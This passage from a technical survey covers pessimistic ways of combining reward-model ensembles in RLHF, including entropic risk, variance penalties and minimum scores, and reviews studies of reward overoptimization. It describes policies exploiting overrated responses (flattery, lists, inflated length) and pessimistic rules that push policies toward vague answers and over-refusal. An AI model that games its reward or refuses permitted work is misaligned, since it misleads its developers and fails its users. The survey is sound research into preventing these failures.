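Response A has scores of 6, 7, 6, 6 and 1. With β = 2, the adversary puts 77% of the weight on the strict rater's 1, about 6% on each 6 and 4% on the 7. This lowers the average from 5.2 to 2.18. The divergence is 0.76, so the adversary's penalty is 2 × 0.76 = 1.52, and the pessimistic score is 2.18 + 1.52 = 3.70.

The same formula can also be interpreted without an adversary. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) presents it as a certainty equivalent, the sure score that a cautious decision-maker would accept in place of an uncertain one. (The paper's β is the inverse of the one used here.) This interpretation helps in judging the size of β. A coin flip between β points above the mean and β points below has a certainty equivalent about 0.43β below the mean. With β = 2, the decision-maker would give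 up to about 0.87 points to avoid a gamble of plus or minus 2 points.

### The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty as special cases

When β is very large, distorting p costs too much, the adversary leaves it alone, and the score is the plain mean. When β is close to zero, distortion is almost free. To see what happens then, factor the lowest score out of the formula:

pessimistic score = lowest score − β ln[(1/K) Σ e^(−(rⱼ − lowest score)/β)]

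As β shrinks, every term in the sum goes to zero except those of the raters that gave the lowest score, which each equal 1. The logarithm therefore approaches a constant, and β times that constant goes to zero, leaving the minimum. At any β, the combined score lies between the minimum and the mean, and at most β ln K above the minimum. With five raters and β = 1, a single score of 1 therefore caps the combined score at 2.61, however high the other four scores are.

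The variance penalty comes from assuming that the uncertainty is normal. For a normal distribution, E[e^(−r/β)] equals e^(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and taking −β times the logarithm gives exactly

μ − σ²/(2β)

This is the penalized score with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions the expression continues:

μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …

where κ₃, the average cubed deviation from the mean, measures how lopsided the scores are. It is negative for A, where one rater is far below the rest, and positive for B, where two raters are far above. The exact formula thus lowers A and raises B compared with the variance penalty. At β = 2 (λ = 0.25), the penalty gives A 4.06 and B 1.84, while the exact formula gives them 3.70 and 3.27. The cruder rule separates the good answer from the flattering one much better here, because it treats the flattering raters' high scores as a warning and the exact formula gives some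 credit for them.

The standard-deviation rule fits in too, if the adversary has a budget instead of a price. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) uses an adversary of this kind, though it applies the adversary to training losses on stretches of text. Q may be any distribution with KL(Q, p) ≤ ρ, and a search over a single number then finds the matching strength. For scores, the lowest average within the budget is

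maximum over β of [−β ln E[e^(−r/β)] − βρ]

If the uncertainty is normal, the best β is σ/√(2ρ) and the pessimistic score is μ − σ√(2ρ). A budget of ρ = 0.5 therefore gives the mean minus one standard deviation. With a fixed β, the deduction is proportional to the variance, so doubling the disagreement σ quadruples the deduction, while with a fixed budget it only doubles. The fixed budget therefore penalizes less when raters disagree very strongly on a few responses.

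### The optimistic version

Changing the signs gives a formula that rewards uncertainty:

optimistic score = β ln E[e^(r/β)]

*Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (2025) describes a general theory in which the pessimistic and optimistic versions differ only in whether Q is chosen to minimize or maximize the result. Hahami and colleagues derive the optimistic version differently. They shift the scores so that the highest possible is zero and assume that a response with score r succeeds with probability e^(r/β). Averaging over the uncertain score gives a success probability of E[e^(r/β)]. Using Bayes' rule to reweight the starting model's responses by that probability produces the same policy as training on the optimistic score.

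They call this the Bayesian-optimal use of an uncertain reward model when there is no concern about robustness. That claim depends mostly on the assumption about success. The usual training objective is linear in the score, so a developer who trusts p and wants the highest average quality should use the plain mean. Optimism makes sense when a great response gains more than a bad one loses, for example when someone will test every draft and keep only the best. It is also useful for choosing which responses people label next, since the reward model learns more from labels on uncertain responses. *RewardUQ* lists several methods that add an uncertainty bonus for this purpose.

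Both uses rely on a later check to catch the failures. A policy in final training has no such check and will learn to produce whatever the raters overrate. With β = 2, the optimistic scores for A, B and C are 5.89, 8.23 and 3.66, so B's lead, which is narrow under the mean, becomes wide.

### What five scores can support

All the penalties need an estimate of the spread, which is imprecise with only a few raters. For normal scores, the relative error of a variance estimated from K raters is about √(2/(K − 1)). Hahami and colleagues note that this is 71% for K = 5. It is still 29% for 25 raters, and reducing it to 10% would take about 200. Two responses with the same true uncertainty can therefore easily receive penalties that differ by a factor of two or more, and best-of-n sampling will favor responses whose raters happened to agree.

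Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles because third and higher moments are even harder to estimate. With a finite sample, the exponential formula gives a score that is somewhat too high on average, and at small β a single low score dominates the result.

They also point out a serious weakness in their recommendation. The variance penalty can push a response's score below the lowest score any rater gave, which no reweighting of the raters could justify. They illustrate this with ten raters, eight of whom score a response highly while two flag it. In the constructed example, B's score falls below its lowest rating of 2 once λ exceeds 0.24, and it reaches −1.72 at λ = 0.5. Even the mean minus one standard deviation puts B at 1.63. This may do no harm when choosing among a few responses, since B should lose anyway. In reinforcement learning, the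 size of the score matters as well as the ranking, so the penalty can make the policy avoid disagreement far more strongly than any rater's opinion warrants. An easy safeguard is to raise any score that falls below the lowest rating to that rating.

### The rules applied to the example

The variances of the scores for A, B and C are 4.56, 14.24 and 0.24. The rules give the following results, where the sum of ln P uses a reference score of 4 for every rater.

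| Rule | A | B | C | Picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.20 | 5.40 | 3.60 | B |
| Mean − 0.1 × variance | 4.74 | 3.98 | 3.58 | A |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 2.92 | −1.72 | 3.48 | C |
| Mean − standard deviation | 3.06 | 1.63 | 3.11 | C |
| Exponential, β = 2 | 3.70 | 3.27 | 3.54 | A |
| Exponential, β = 1 | 2.59 | 2.75 | 3.48 | C |
| Second-lowest score | 6 | 2 | 3 | A |
| Sum of ln P | −3.48 | −5.57 | −4.71 | A |
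| Minimum | 1 | 2 | 3 | C |

With the variance penalty, B scores highest for λ below about 0.02, A from there to about 0.37, and C above that. The upper limit is 1.6/4.32, the value of λ at which A's score, 5.2 − 4.56λ, falls to C's, 3.6 − 0.24λ. Both limits assume that the variance is the sum of squared deviations divided by K, as in Coste and colleagues' work. Hahami and colleagues divide by K − 1, which makes five-rater variances a quarter larger and both limits a fifth smaller. The same λ may therefore give different penalties in different software.

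The exponential formula picks A for β between about 1.8 and 23, which corresponds to λ between 0.02 and 0.28. At β = 1, it prefers the vague C and ranks the flattering B above A. This is because strong pessimism comes close to judging each response by its lowest score, and A's lowest score is below B's.

The second-lowest score matches the true quality of all three responses only because the panel has exactly one strict rater. A second one that also gave A a 1 would lower A's second-lowest score from 6 to 1. The sum of ln P does well for a more robust reason. Scores far above the reference add almost nothing, so the flattering raters' 10s barely help B. Scores below the reference reduce the sum roughly in proportion to the shortfall, so one harsh score isn't enough to rule A out. The result still depends on the reference score, since lowering it from 4 to 2 makes the sum pick C.

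### Setting the strength

Hahami and colleagues propose a default that needs no tuning. They set the weight on the adversary's penalty equal to β, the weight on the KL penalty already in the policy's training objective. They say they do this for simplicity and that the weights play different roles. The KL weight limits how far the policy moves, and the adversary's weight represents distrust of the scores.

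The default can also give extreme values. Coste and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.01 in their main reinforcement learning runs, for which the default would be λ = 50. They found that λ = 0.5, a hundred times smaller, worked best for best-of-n sampling. In the constructed example, λ = 50 would give A a score of −223 and C a score of −8.

Coste and colleagues also found that most reasonable values of λ worked well, and they suggest that it may not need tuning. Their ensemble members differed only in random seed, so none of them resembled a strict rater that systematically dislikes definite answers. With such a rater, the right λ can depend on how severe that rater is. If the strict rater had given A a 3 instead of a 1, A would keep the highest penalized score until λ reached 1.25 instead of 0.37. Their value of 0.5 also depends on the score units of their reward models, so it doesn't carry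 over to other units.

The scores alone are not enough to choose the strength λ. If the strict rater gave A a 1 because it spotted an invented citation that the other raters missed, C would be the better response, and any λ above 0.37 would be right. Choosing λ therefore requires a measure of true quality that doesn't depend on these scores, which can be used to compare the responses selected by several values of λ and keep the value that selects the best ones.

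The choice of responses for this test matters. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies the closely related problem of correcting a language-model judge with a limited number of expert labels before training against it. A judge can be accurate on nearly everything the starting model writes and still overrate a few rare responses, and optimization then makes those responses more likely. The paper's simplified model has one good answer and a number of bad ones that the judge overrates. If there are 100 bad answers with a combined probability of 1 in 1,000, the paper's theorem implies that even 71,000 expert labels on ordinary responses would very probably leave some bad answers uncorrected, and strong optimization would then steer the policy toward them.

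Their remedy, envelope sampling, collects labels on responses from a model already optimized against the uncorrected judge, giving extra weight to responses the model rarely produces. About 1,500 labels are then enough to correct every bad answer with 95% probability. The method assumes that the judge is not too far from the truth, which a developer typically cannot verify. In experiments with clinical notes and a controlled sycophancy task, correcting the judge on envelope samples reduced the exploitation, but correcting it on the starting model's responses did not.

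Tuning λ on ordinary responses has the same problem. Few of them are badly overrated, so a penalty has little to correct and mostly lowers the scores of good responses on which the raters happened to disagree. Tuning on them will therefore select a λ close to zero, which is too low for a policy that searches hard for high scores. A fairer test runs the search at its intended strength, once with no penalty and once with each candidate λ, and uses the expert labels on the responses each run selects. The useful range in the example spans a factor of 18, so candidates can be spaced a factor of two or three apart.

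## What pessimistic scoring prevents

Testing whether pessimism works requires searching hard for high scores and measuring quality in a way the search can't influence. Coste and colleagues ran the first such test on ensembles of language reward models, and pessimism did very well. Two months later, Eisenstein and colleagues published a similar study using human preference data and reached a much more negative conclusion.

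### Five reward models against a gold model

Coste and colleagues borrowed Gao and colleagues' gold-model design. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, was trained on human preferences, and compared pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters. Because human annotators often disagree about a quarter of the time, the team also prepared a version of the data with 25% of the labels flipped. Most experiments used an ensemble of five proxies with 44 million parameters each.

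Best-of-n sampling searched up to 12,500 responses per prompt. On clean labels, none of the ensemble rules overoptimized. On noisy labels, the plain mean did, but the worst-case rule and the variance penalty did not. The final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than those of a typical single reward model on clean labels, and up to about 75% higher on noisy ones. All three rules, including the mean, made these gains, so they mostly show the value of having five reward models instead of one, though they are often credited to pessimism. The specific benefit of pessimism was to keep quality from declining under noise.

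In reinforcement learning, both pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it without a KL penalty. These experiments ran for 3,000 steps of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits the size of each update. Adding a small KL weight of 0.01 eliminated overoptimization with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, twenty times larger, and the policy then improved much less. Overoptimization was probably harder to prevent with PPO than with best-of-n sampling because PPO moved the policy further from its starting point. Best-of-12,500 has a KL divergence of about 8.4, whereas PPO runs could reach 150 (by a somewhat different estimate).

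During PPO with noisy labels, the variance of the five models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty. A policy trained on the mean thus drifts toward responses that some models overrate. Because the penalty directly discourages variance, the smaller increase alone would be little evidence that the penalty helps, but the gold scores also improved.

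The benefit persisted when the proxies had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy. Using four members worked noticeably better than using three, and adding a fifth helped little.

### Human preferences and a more negative verdict

Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task, with five fine-tuning runs from each of five pretraining runs, and repeated this at three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. This let them compare two kinds of five-member ensemble. The members of a fine-tune ensemble share a pretraining run and differ only in their fine-tuning seed, as in Coste and colleagues' work, while the members of a pretrain ensemble come from different pretraining runs.

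The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that are consistent with the article. A larger reward model evaluated the responses. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which the evaluator preferred the selected response to one from the starting policy. These results are for the largest reward models used for selection, which chose the best of 64 summaries or 32 replies.

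| Rule | Summaries, pretrain | Summaries, fine-tune | Replies, pretrain | Replies, fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90.0 | 87.3 | 81.6 | 80.5 |
| Mean − standard deviation | 89.5 | 87.2 | 79.7 | 78.8 |
| Median | 88.9 | 86.7 | 79.8 | 79.0 |
| Minimum | 88.3 | 86.8 | 79.2 | 78.8 |

A typical single reward model reached 85.3% on summaries and 77.9% on replies. Using five models instead of one added 2 points on summaries, and varying their pretraining added almost 3 more. The choice of rule for combining scores mattered less, and the plain mean scored highest in every column. Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives.

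Pessimistic scoring did help with the smallest reward models on summaries, where the pretrain ensemble reached 72.1% with the mean, 72.7% with the minimum and 73.1% with the standard-deviation rule. The team suggests that high variance is a bigger problem in that setting. This fits Coste and colleagues' results, since their proxy reward models were even smaller.

In reinforcement learning, the evaluator's score sometimes fell while the training score kept rising. This was worst with single reward models and common with fine-tune ensembles, but happened with pretrain ensembles only at the smallest size. In the dialogue runs with the smallest reward models, halving the KL weight from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the evaluator's score from 1.03 to −0.35 for a single reward model and from 1.50 to 0.04 for the mean of a fine-tune ensemble. For the mean of a pretrain ensemble, it fell only from 1.75 to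 1.22. At the lower weight, subtracting a standard deviation from the mean helped the fine-tune ensemble slightly (0.24 instead of 0.04) but hurt the pretrain ensemble (0.64 instead of 1.22).

### Why pretraining matters more than the last seed

An ensemble can only correct an error that some of its members don't make. Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much reward models share errors by using one model to choose the best of 64 summaries and the others to score its choice. With the largest models, the chooser scored its choice 2.21 points above an average summary. The improvement was 1.96 points when scored by models with the same pretraining, and 1.68 when scored by models with different pretraining. If the last figure is closest to the truth, the chooser overstated the improvement by 0.53 points, and scores from models that shared its pretraining revealed only about half of that.

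Pretraining several models just to diversify an ensemble is expensive. A developer can instead build reward models on existing base models, but this may not help much because the errors of judges from different companies are highly correlated.

An evaluator can miss the same errors as the ensemble even if it was pretrained differently. The evaluator in the table was trained on the same preference data as the reward models it judged, so the team also used a language-model judge that had not been trained on those data. This judge found more overoptimization in the reinforcement learning runs but still preferred the ensembles to single reward models.

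### Habits that the ensemble did not prevent

Eisenstein and colleagues also compared the trained policies' responses with those in the preference data. In the dialogue data, about 8% of responses contained a list, whether annotators had preferred or rejected them. After reinforcement learning, about half of the policy's responses contained one. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length, and the passages they copied from the original post were about twice as long. Summaries trained for consistency with the article became shorter and dropped numbers, presumably because the article is less likely to contradict a summary that makes few claims.

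The same habits appeared whether the policy trained on the ensemble or on its individual members. The team attributes this to where the members disagree, which is mainly on borderline cases where the data don't settle which response is better. On responses far from the data, the members can all extend a learned tendency in the same direction. For example, annotators slightly preferred longer summaries, and the policy learned to write summaries far longer than those typical of the data.

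A pessimistic rule might have limited the use of lists, because only three of the five members drove the share of lists to about 50% when used alone. The team tracked these habits only for the mean, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have. The members agreed more closely on length and factual consistency, so a pessimistic rule would probably have made little difference there.

### Why the two studies disagree

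The most important difference is probably the source of the labels. In Coste and colleagues' experiment, the gold model both labeled the data and judged the results. If it scored lists too highly, a proxy that learned to do the same would have been counted as correct. The added noise was random, so it contained no consistent bias for all five proxies to learn. Human labels do contain consistent biases, which every reward model trained on them can learn.

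Eisenstein and colleagues also trained longer, running reinforcement learning for 20,000 steps, roughly to convergence, at each of several KL weights. Coste and colleagues ran 3,000 steps and, in their main comparison, used the KL weight that gave each method its best final score. This setup is reasonable for finding the best achievable result, but it gives the policy less opportunity to exploit the remaining errors.

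The kind of diversity doesn't explain why Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion than Coste and colleagues. Eisenstein and colleagues' pretrain ensembles were more diverse than any that Coste and colleagues used, which should have improved their results. Their fine-tune ensembles were the same kind as Coste and colleagues', and overoptimization occurred with these in many cases.

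A later experiment nearly isolates the effect of the labels. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, largely followed Coste and colleagues' procedure but trained their reward models on human preferences. They compared ensembles of four reward models, built on a 1.1-billion-parameter language model, with their own design, which trains several specialized subnetworks and merges them into one reward model. A language-model judge compared the resulting policies. The policy trained with the strongest version of their design won 22.0% of comparisons and lost 17.6% against one trained on the ensemble mean. Against the variance penalty it won 23.9% and lost 13.7%, and against the minimum it won 28.3% and lost 11.5%. By these results, the mean was the best of the three ensemble rules and the minimum was the worst, as in Eisenstein and colleagues' work.

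This comparison is indirect, because the ensemble policies were never tested against each other, and about 60% of the comparisons were ties. Still, it casts doubt on the minimum as a safe default for reward models trained on the same human data. The ensemble also took about four times as long to score responses as a single model, whereas the merged model took no longer.

The results are easiest to reconcile if pessimism helps mainly when the reward models have a lot of estimation error, as tiny proxies trained on randomly corrupted labels do. Larger models and better data leave less of this error, and averaging removes much of the rest, so more of the errors that remain are shared by the ensemble members.

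### Pessimism without a separate reward model

More recent methods build pessimism into other parts of training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is one of the methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, and the policy itself then implies a score for each response:

implied score = β × ln(policy's probability / starting model's probability)

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) found that DPO policies improved for the first few passes through the data and then got substantially worse. Stopping early did not fix this, because the loss on held-out comparisons was a poor guide to response quality.

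The PEPO method splits the comparisons into two to four separate parts and trains a policy on each. The policies share one frozen language model and differ only in small sets of added weights, so the ensemble needs little extra memory. Because a higher probability implies a higher score, PEPO can apply the worst-case rule to probabilities. For every token (a word or piece of a word), the practical version takes the lowest probability from any policy, then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

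Suppose one member gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0, while another gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The average favors the first word, at 0.45. Taking the lower probability for each word gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0, which rescale to 0.33, 0.67 and 0. This method favors the second word, which neither member ranked first but both gave a probability of at least 0.2.

Barla and colleagues tested this on language models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. With enough members, PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off, while DPO's fell. They also compared PEPO with two other pessimistic variants of DPO, taking each method at its best point in training. A Llama model trained with PEPO beat its starting version on 76.1% of prompts, compared with 70.7% and 69.7% for the two alternatives. For a Mistral model, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. Two or three members were usually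 enough, and adding more could worsen results because each member learned from less data.

The exact version of the method applies the minimum to whole responses. The sampler proposes a response from one member and accepts it only if the other members also give it a high enough probability. As training went on, fewer complete responses had a high enough probability under every member, and evaluation on 805 prompts took about 80 hours on one processor, compared with about an hour and a quarter for the token version. A milder rule for whole responses, the mean probability minus a small multiple of the standard deviation, cut the time to about 4 hours and gave a higher win rate than the token version.

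The paper proves that how much data the method needs depends on how well the data cover good responses, not every possible response. The proof covers a simplified setting with a finite list of prompts and responses, and assumes that the labels reflect true quality apart from random variation. In the experiments, all the comparisons were based on GPT-4's ratings, so although splitting the data gives the members different samples, they all learn GPT-4's preferences, including any mistaken ones.

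### Holding the policy back where scores are uncertain

Another option is to leave the mean score alone and make the KL penalty depend on uncertainty. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, train the policy to maximize the average of

mean score − variance × ln(policy's probability / starting model's probability)

The policy can still move freely toward responses on which the reward models agree, but it incurs a large penalty for moving toward disputed ones. In the constructed example, the penalty for making a response ten times as likely as in the starting model is 10.5 points for A, 32.8 for B and only 0.6 for C. This discourages the policy from favoring the flattering B, but it also penalizes the useful A much more than the vague C.

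The team trained 80 policies with the variance-aware penalty and 80 with ordinary PPO. In one setting, a small policy (GPT-2) trained against ten reward models that differed only in their training runs, and a larger reward model measured true quality. Under ordinary PPO, 29% of the policies ended up worse than the starting model, compared with 5% under the penalty. Average quality was 0.34 with the penalty and 0.31 without it, which is not a statistically significant difference. The penalty made bad outcomes less likely by making the runs more alike, without improving the typical run.

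In six further settings, language-model judges gave each response a range of plausible scores, and the share of policies that ended up worse than the starting model fell by 5 to 29 percentage points. But the team defined true quality as the midpoint of the judge's own range, so if a judge placed the whole range too high for flattering responses, the test would count the inflated score as true quality. The theory doesn't cover this kind of bias either, because it assumes that errors average zero and are independent across responses.

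### Finding a reward model's errors by searching for them

Ensembles look for errors through disagreement. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, instead search for responses that a single reward model overrates and retrain it to score them lower. At each step of their method, PET, the starting model writes 64 responses to a prompt and the reward model picks its favorite. Training then adjusts the reward model to reduce

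score of the favorite − score of a reference response + c × prediction loss

where the prediction loss measures how badly the model fits the human comparisons and c sets its importance. The first part of the formula pushes down the score of whatever the search finds. The loss resists when the human data support that score, which keeps the model from becoming pessimistic about everything.

The team tested this on Reddit summaries with models of 1 billion parameters, using a language-model judge to compare the results with human-written summaries. Choosing the best of 64 responses with the retrained reward model won 39.2% of comparisons, against 32.0% with the original. The reinforcement learning results were more striking:

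| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without a KL penalty, the original reward model produced a useless policy, while the pessimistic one produced the best policy in the comparison, at 40.8%. That policy had a divergence of 114 from its starting point, so a large divergence is not always a sign of overoptimization. But the original reward model with an ordinary KL penalty did almost as well, at 40.2%. On this task, PET mostly substituted for the KL penalty, and using both made the policy worse. PET had a clearer advantage on a film-review task, where the policy had to write positive continuations and the true score was known. It reached 98.3% there, compared with 95.0% for DPO and 91.8% for PPO with a KL penalty.

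PET doesn't need disagreement, so it may catch some errors that an ensemble misses. For example, the human comparisons did not favor lists, so the prediction loss would do little to keep their scores high. But if annotators really do prefer flattering answers, lowering the scores of those answers would increase the loss, so the retrained model will probably keep scoring them highly.

Another alternative to using disagreement between raters is to measure how unfamiliar a response is. Eisenstein and colleagues recommended methods that account for distance from the preference data, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) develops one for best-of-n sampling. It builds on random network distillation, in which one network is trained to imitate a fixed random network on familiar examples. The imitation tends to be poor on unfamiliar inputs, so a large error can serve as a warning. The paper proves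 that this kind of caution can improve on ordinary best-of-n, but only in a deliberately simplified setting that it does not present as a realistic model of language.

Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, address the same unreliability outside the preference data. They propose pessimistic training objectives, prove that these are robust to overoptimization, and give two practical algorithms for optimizing them, P3O and PRPO.

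Protection during one stage of training may not carry over to the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that training a reasoning model conservatively on a fixed dataset can amplify reward hacking when the model later learns online. It recommends calibrating pessimism rather than maximizing it. Developers should therefore test the policy again after any further training.

### Which errors pessimism stops

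Pessimistic scoring works best when raters make errors independently. Suppose each of five raters has a 30% chance of badly overrating any given bad response. If their errors are independent, all five overrate the same response only 0.24% of the time. A search through 16 bad responses will then rarely find one that scores well under the worst-case rule, but a search through 12,500 will find about 30. If the raters always make the same errors, the larger search will find about 3,750, as many as with one rater. Pessimistic scoring thus makes exploitable responses rarer, but a large enough search may still find them, which is a good reason to keep a small KL penalty, as Coste and colleagues did.

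Pessimistic scoring can protect against errors that affect only some raters, including those caused by random differences between training runs, overfitting to noisy labels, gaps in one rater's data, or flattery. Taking the minimum score requires only one unaffected rater, whereas an uncertainty penalty requires enough unaffected raters, or scores far enough from the others, to produce a large spread.

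A stronger penalty for disagreement mainly lowers the scores of answers that the raters score differently, and doesn't change the score of an answer that they all overrate equally. Pessimistic scoring also doesn't help a good answer that one rater underrates, and using the lowest rater's score makes that error worse.

Adding a rater with different evidence can help far more than strengthening the penalty. If five flattered raters all give B a 10, adding a fact-checker that scores it 2 lowers the mean only to 8.7 but the minimum to 2.

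## What pessimistic scoring costs in usefulness

A rule that lowers scores whenever raters disagree will also lower the scores of some good responses. The loss in usefulness depends on why the raters disagree and on how strongly the policy is optimized for high scores.

### One low score can veto a good response

The worst-case rule stops flattery because it needs only one rater that isn't fooled. For the same reason, a good response gets a low score if even one rater underrates it.

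Suppose each of five raters has a 5% chance of badly underrating any given good response. If their errors are independent, at least one rater will do so 23% of the time, or 40% of the time with ten raters. If the raters always make the same errors, the chance stays at 5%. Independent errors therefore make the minimum score better at catching bad responses but also more likely to reject good ones.

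Random vetoes do little harm when the policy can write several good responses to a prompt. If four candidates in a best-of-n search are good, the five independent raters will veto all four only about 0.3% of the time. A strict rater that marks down every definite answer is more damaging, because it vetoes all four and drawing more candidates doesn't help. A broken rater can be worse still, because if the software records a zero when a judge's output is unreadable, the minimum is zero however good the response is.

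An uncertainty penalty can lower the combined score less than taking the minimum does when one rater disagrees slightly, but more when the disagreement is large. Suppose four of five raters agree and the fifth scores the response d points lower. The mean falls by d/5 and the variance rises by 0.16d². With λ = 0.5, a gap of 5 points lowers the combined score by 3, while the minimum falls by 5. At a gap of 10 points, both rules lower the score by 10, and beyond that the penalty lowers it more.

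### Unusual responses lose more

Reward models tend to disagree more about responses unlike those in their training data. Some of these responses are exploits and some are unusually good, but the penalty for disagreement lowers the scores of both.

Suppose five raters score two responses, one ordinary and one unusual. The raters are right on average, and their errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the ordinary response and 2 for the unusual one. The lowest of the five scores is then on average 0.58 points below true quality for the ordinary response and 2.33 points below for the unusual one. The unusual response therefore has to be 1.74 points better for its lowest score to match the ordinary response's on average.

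The unusual response needs a larger lead when there are more raters, 2.31 points with ten and 2.80 with twenty. Going from five raters to ten lowers the expected minimum by 0.19 for the ordinary response and by 0.75 for the unusual one, so the added penalty falls mostly on the response with the noisier scores. Under the plain mean, the unusual response needs no lead, and extra raters only make the comparison more accurate.

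Correlated errors reduce the effect because the error that raters share doesn't spread their scores apart. With a correlation of 0.6, the lead needed with five raters falls from 1.74 to 1.10.

### Vague answers and refusals draw few objections

In the constructed example, the worst-case rule picks the vague answer C over the useful answer A because a vague answer makes few claims that a rater could find wrong.

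Few studies have directly measured this effect in trained policies. Studies of worst-case rules usually report gold scores, win rates or benchmark accuracy, and rarely count refusals or hedged answers. The closest evidence comes from experiments that changed what the score rewards.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a model to abstain when a question has no answer. When the reward included no penalty for abstaining on answerable questions, the model handled unanswerable ones best, but its accuracy on answerable ones dropped sharply and its false refusals rose substantially. *SafeSearch* (2025) reports a similar result for language-model agents that search the web. On 300 prompts from a benchmark of excessive refusal, agents trained with the full method refused less than 15% of the time, while those trained without the helpfulness reward refused more than twice as often.

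Neither experiment tested a rule for combining raters, but both show that refusals become more common when the score doesn't penalize them. Taking the minimum of the raters' scores can create that situation, because a good answer gets no credit for its high helpfulness score when another rater scores it lower. But if the helpfulness rater reliably gives empty answers a very low score, their combined score is also very low, and refusals no longer score best. A panel under a worst-case rule therefore needs at least one rater that penalizes empty answers.

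*FACES* (2026) is one of the few papers to measure how much taking the minimum score reduces usefulness, though it takes the minimum over five qualities of an emotional-support response instead of over five raters. It scored 1,829 candidate responses to 369 prompts with the minimum and with an equal-weight mean, then compared the top quarter under each rule. Critical failures made up 2.4% of the top quarter under the mean, and there were none under the minimum. The average strategy score was 0.325 under the mean and 0.314 under the minimum, a drop of about 3%, and the average outcome score fell from 0.328 to 0.311, or about 5%.

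That loss of usefulness is small, but this case favors taking the minimum, because a very low score on one quality often means a real defect. When five raters judge the same quality, a single very low score may just be one rater's mistake.

### When the lowest score barely varies

In reinforcement learning, the policy learns nothing if every response gets the same score. Under the worst-case rule, a rater that gives almost everything a 1 has nearly this effect, because the minimum stays close to 1 whatever the policy writes.

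The minimum is also a noisier estimate than the mean. For five raters with independent normal errors of variance σ², the mean has an error variance of 0.20σ² and the minimum has 0.45σ². Training on the minimum therefore takes more than twice as many samples to detect the same difference in quality.

Some training algorithms hide this problem by standardizing scores. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score and divides by its standard deviation. Minimums of 1, 1, 1 and 1.2 then produce the same training signal as scores of 1, 1, 1 and 9. Training no longer slows, but if the extra 0.2 is noise, the policy learns from it as strongly as from a real difference. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes a related danger, in which one confusing response with a spuriously extreme score distorts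 the group's mean and standard deviation. That response then gets far too much credit, and good responses end up below average.

### Mixing the lowest score with a trusted one

A natural compromise is to be only partly pessimistic. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, trained a reward model with five output heads on a shared language model. Each head produces a score and an estimate of its own uncertainty. The policy's objective combines the score of the most confident head with the worst case over all five:

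w × (objective under the most confident head) + (1 − w) × (objective under the worst case)

With w = 1 this is ordinary training on one score, and with w = 0 it is purely pessimistic. (The paper calls this weight λ, but it is unrelated to the penalty strength λ used above.) The team argues against w = 0 because it often produces mediocre performance in all situations and ignores the trusted score even when that score is nearly right. Purely pessimistic training also depends heavily on how well the set of heads represents the real uncertainty.

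A Llama model with 8 billion parameters was trained at six values of w and tested on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic. The table shows the change in average accuracy compared with ordinary training.

| Training steps | w = 0.4 | w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | +0.99% | +1.40% |
| 800 | +2.42% | +2.03% |

The advantage grew mainly because performance under ordinary training stalled or declined on some tasks. Yan and colleagues also compared training on the lowest head score with training on the highest. The lowest gave better results on 12 of 16 benchmarks, though it improved more slowly at first on some tasks, such as the science questions in ARC. Training on the mean score gave results between the two, and these tended to decline late in training.

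Their explanation is that a prompt usually has several good answers, so a policy that misses one can still find another, whereas a policy rewarded for a bad answer keeps moving in the wrong direction. This is plausible when the underrating is random, but it doesn't cover a strict rater that underrates all the definite answers.

A further experiment suggests that pessimistic scoring may be stable partly because the policy learns more slowly, which is also one of the method's drawbacks. The team replaced the head scores with random numbers and trained for 200 steps. Performance fell most with random scores, less with the lowest of the five random scores, and least when every score was zero. The lowest of five random numbers varies only about two thirds as much as a single one, so it changes the policy less.

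A well-trained starting model already does well on these benchmarks, so any rule that keeps the policy close to it will look good. This may help explain why pessimism did better here than in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, where the mean usually did better. The benchmarks are also a poor test of whether the policy became vaguer in open conversation.

### One worst case for the whole policy

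*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) argues that penalizing each response separately is too pessimistic and can keep training from finding a good policy. Suppose one rater scores a policy's answers to two prompts at 2 and 8, and another scores them at 8 and 2. Taking the minimum for each answer gives 2 and 2, an average of 2. But each rater gives the policy an average of 5, so neither considers it that bad. The average of the minimums is never higher than the lowest average from any one rater.

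Their method, AdvPO, makes the adversary choose one scoring function for the whole policy. A reward model's last layer multiplies a list of features of the response, e, by a list of learned weights. Zhang and colleagues let the adversary change those weights within a limit b, where changes are cheaper in directions that the preference data say little about. Penalizing each response separately would deduct

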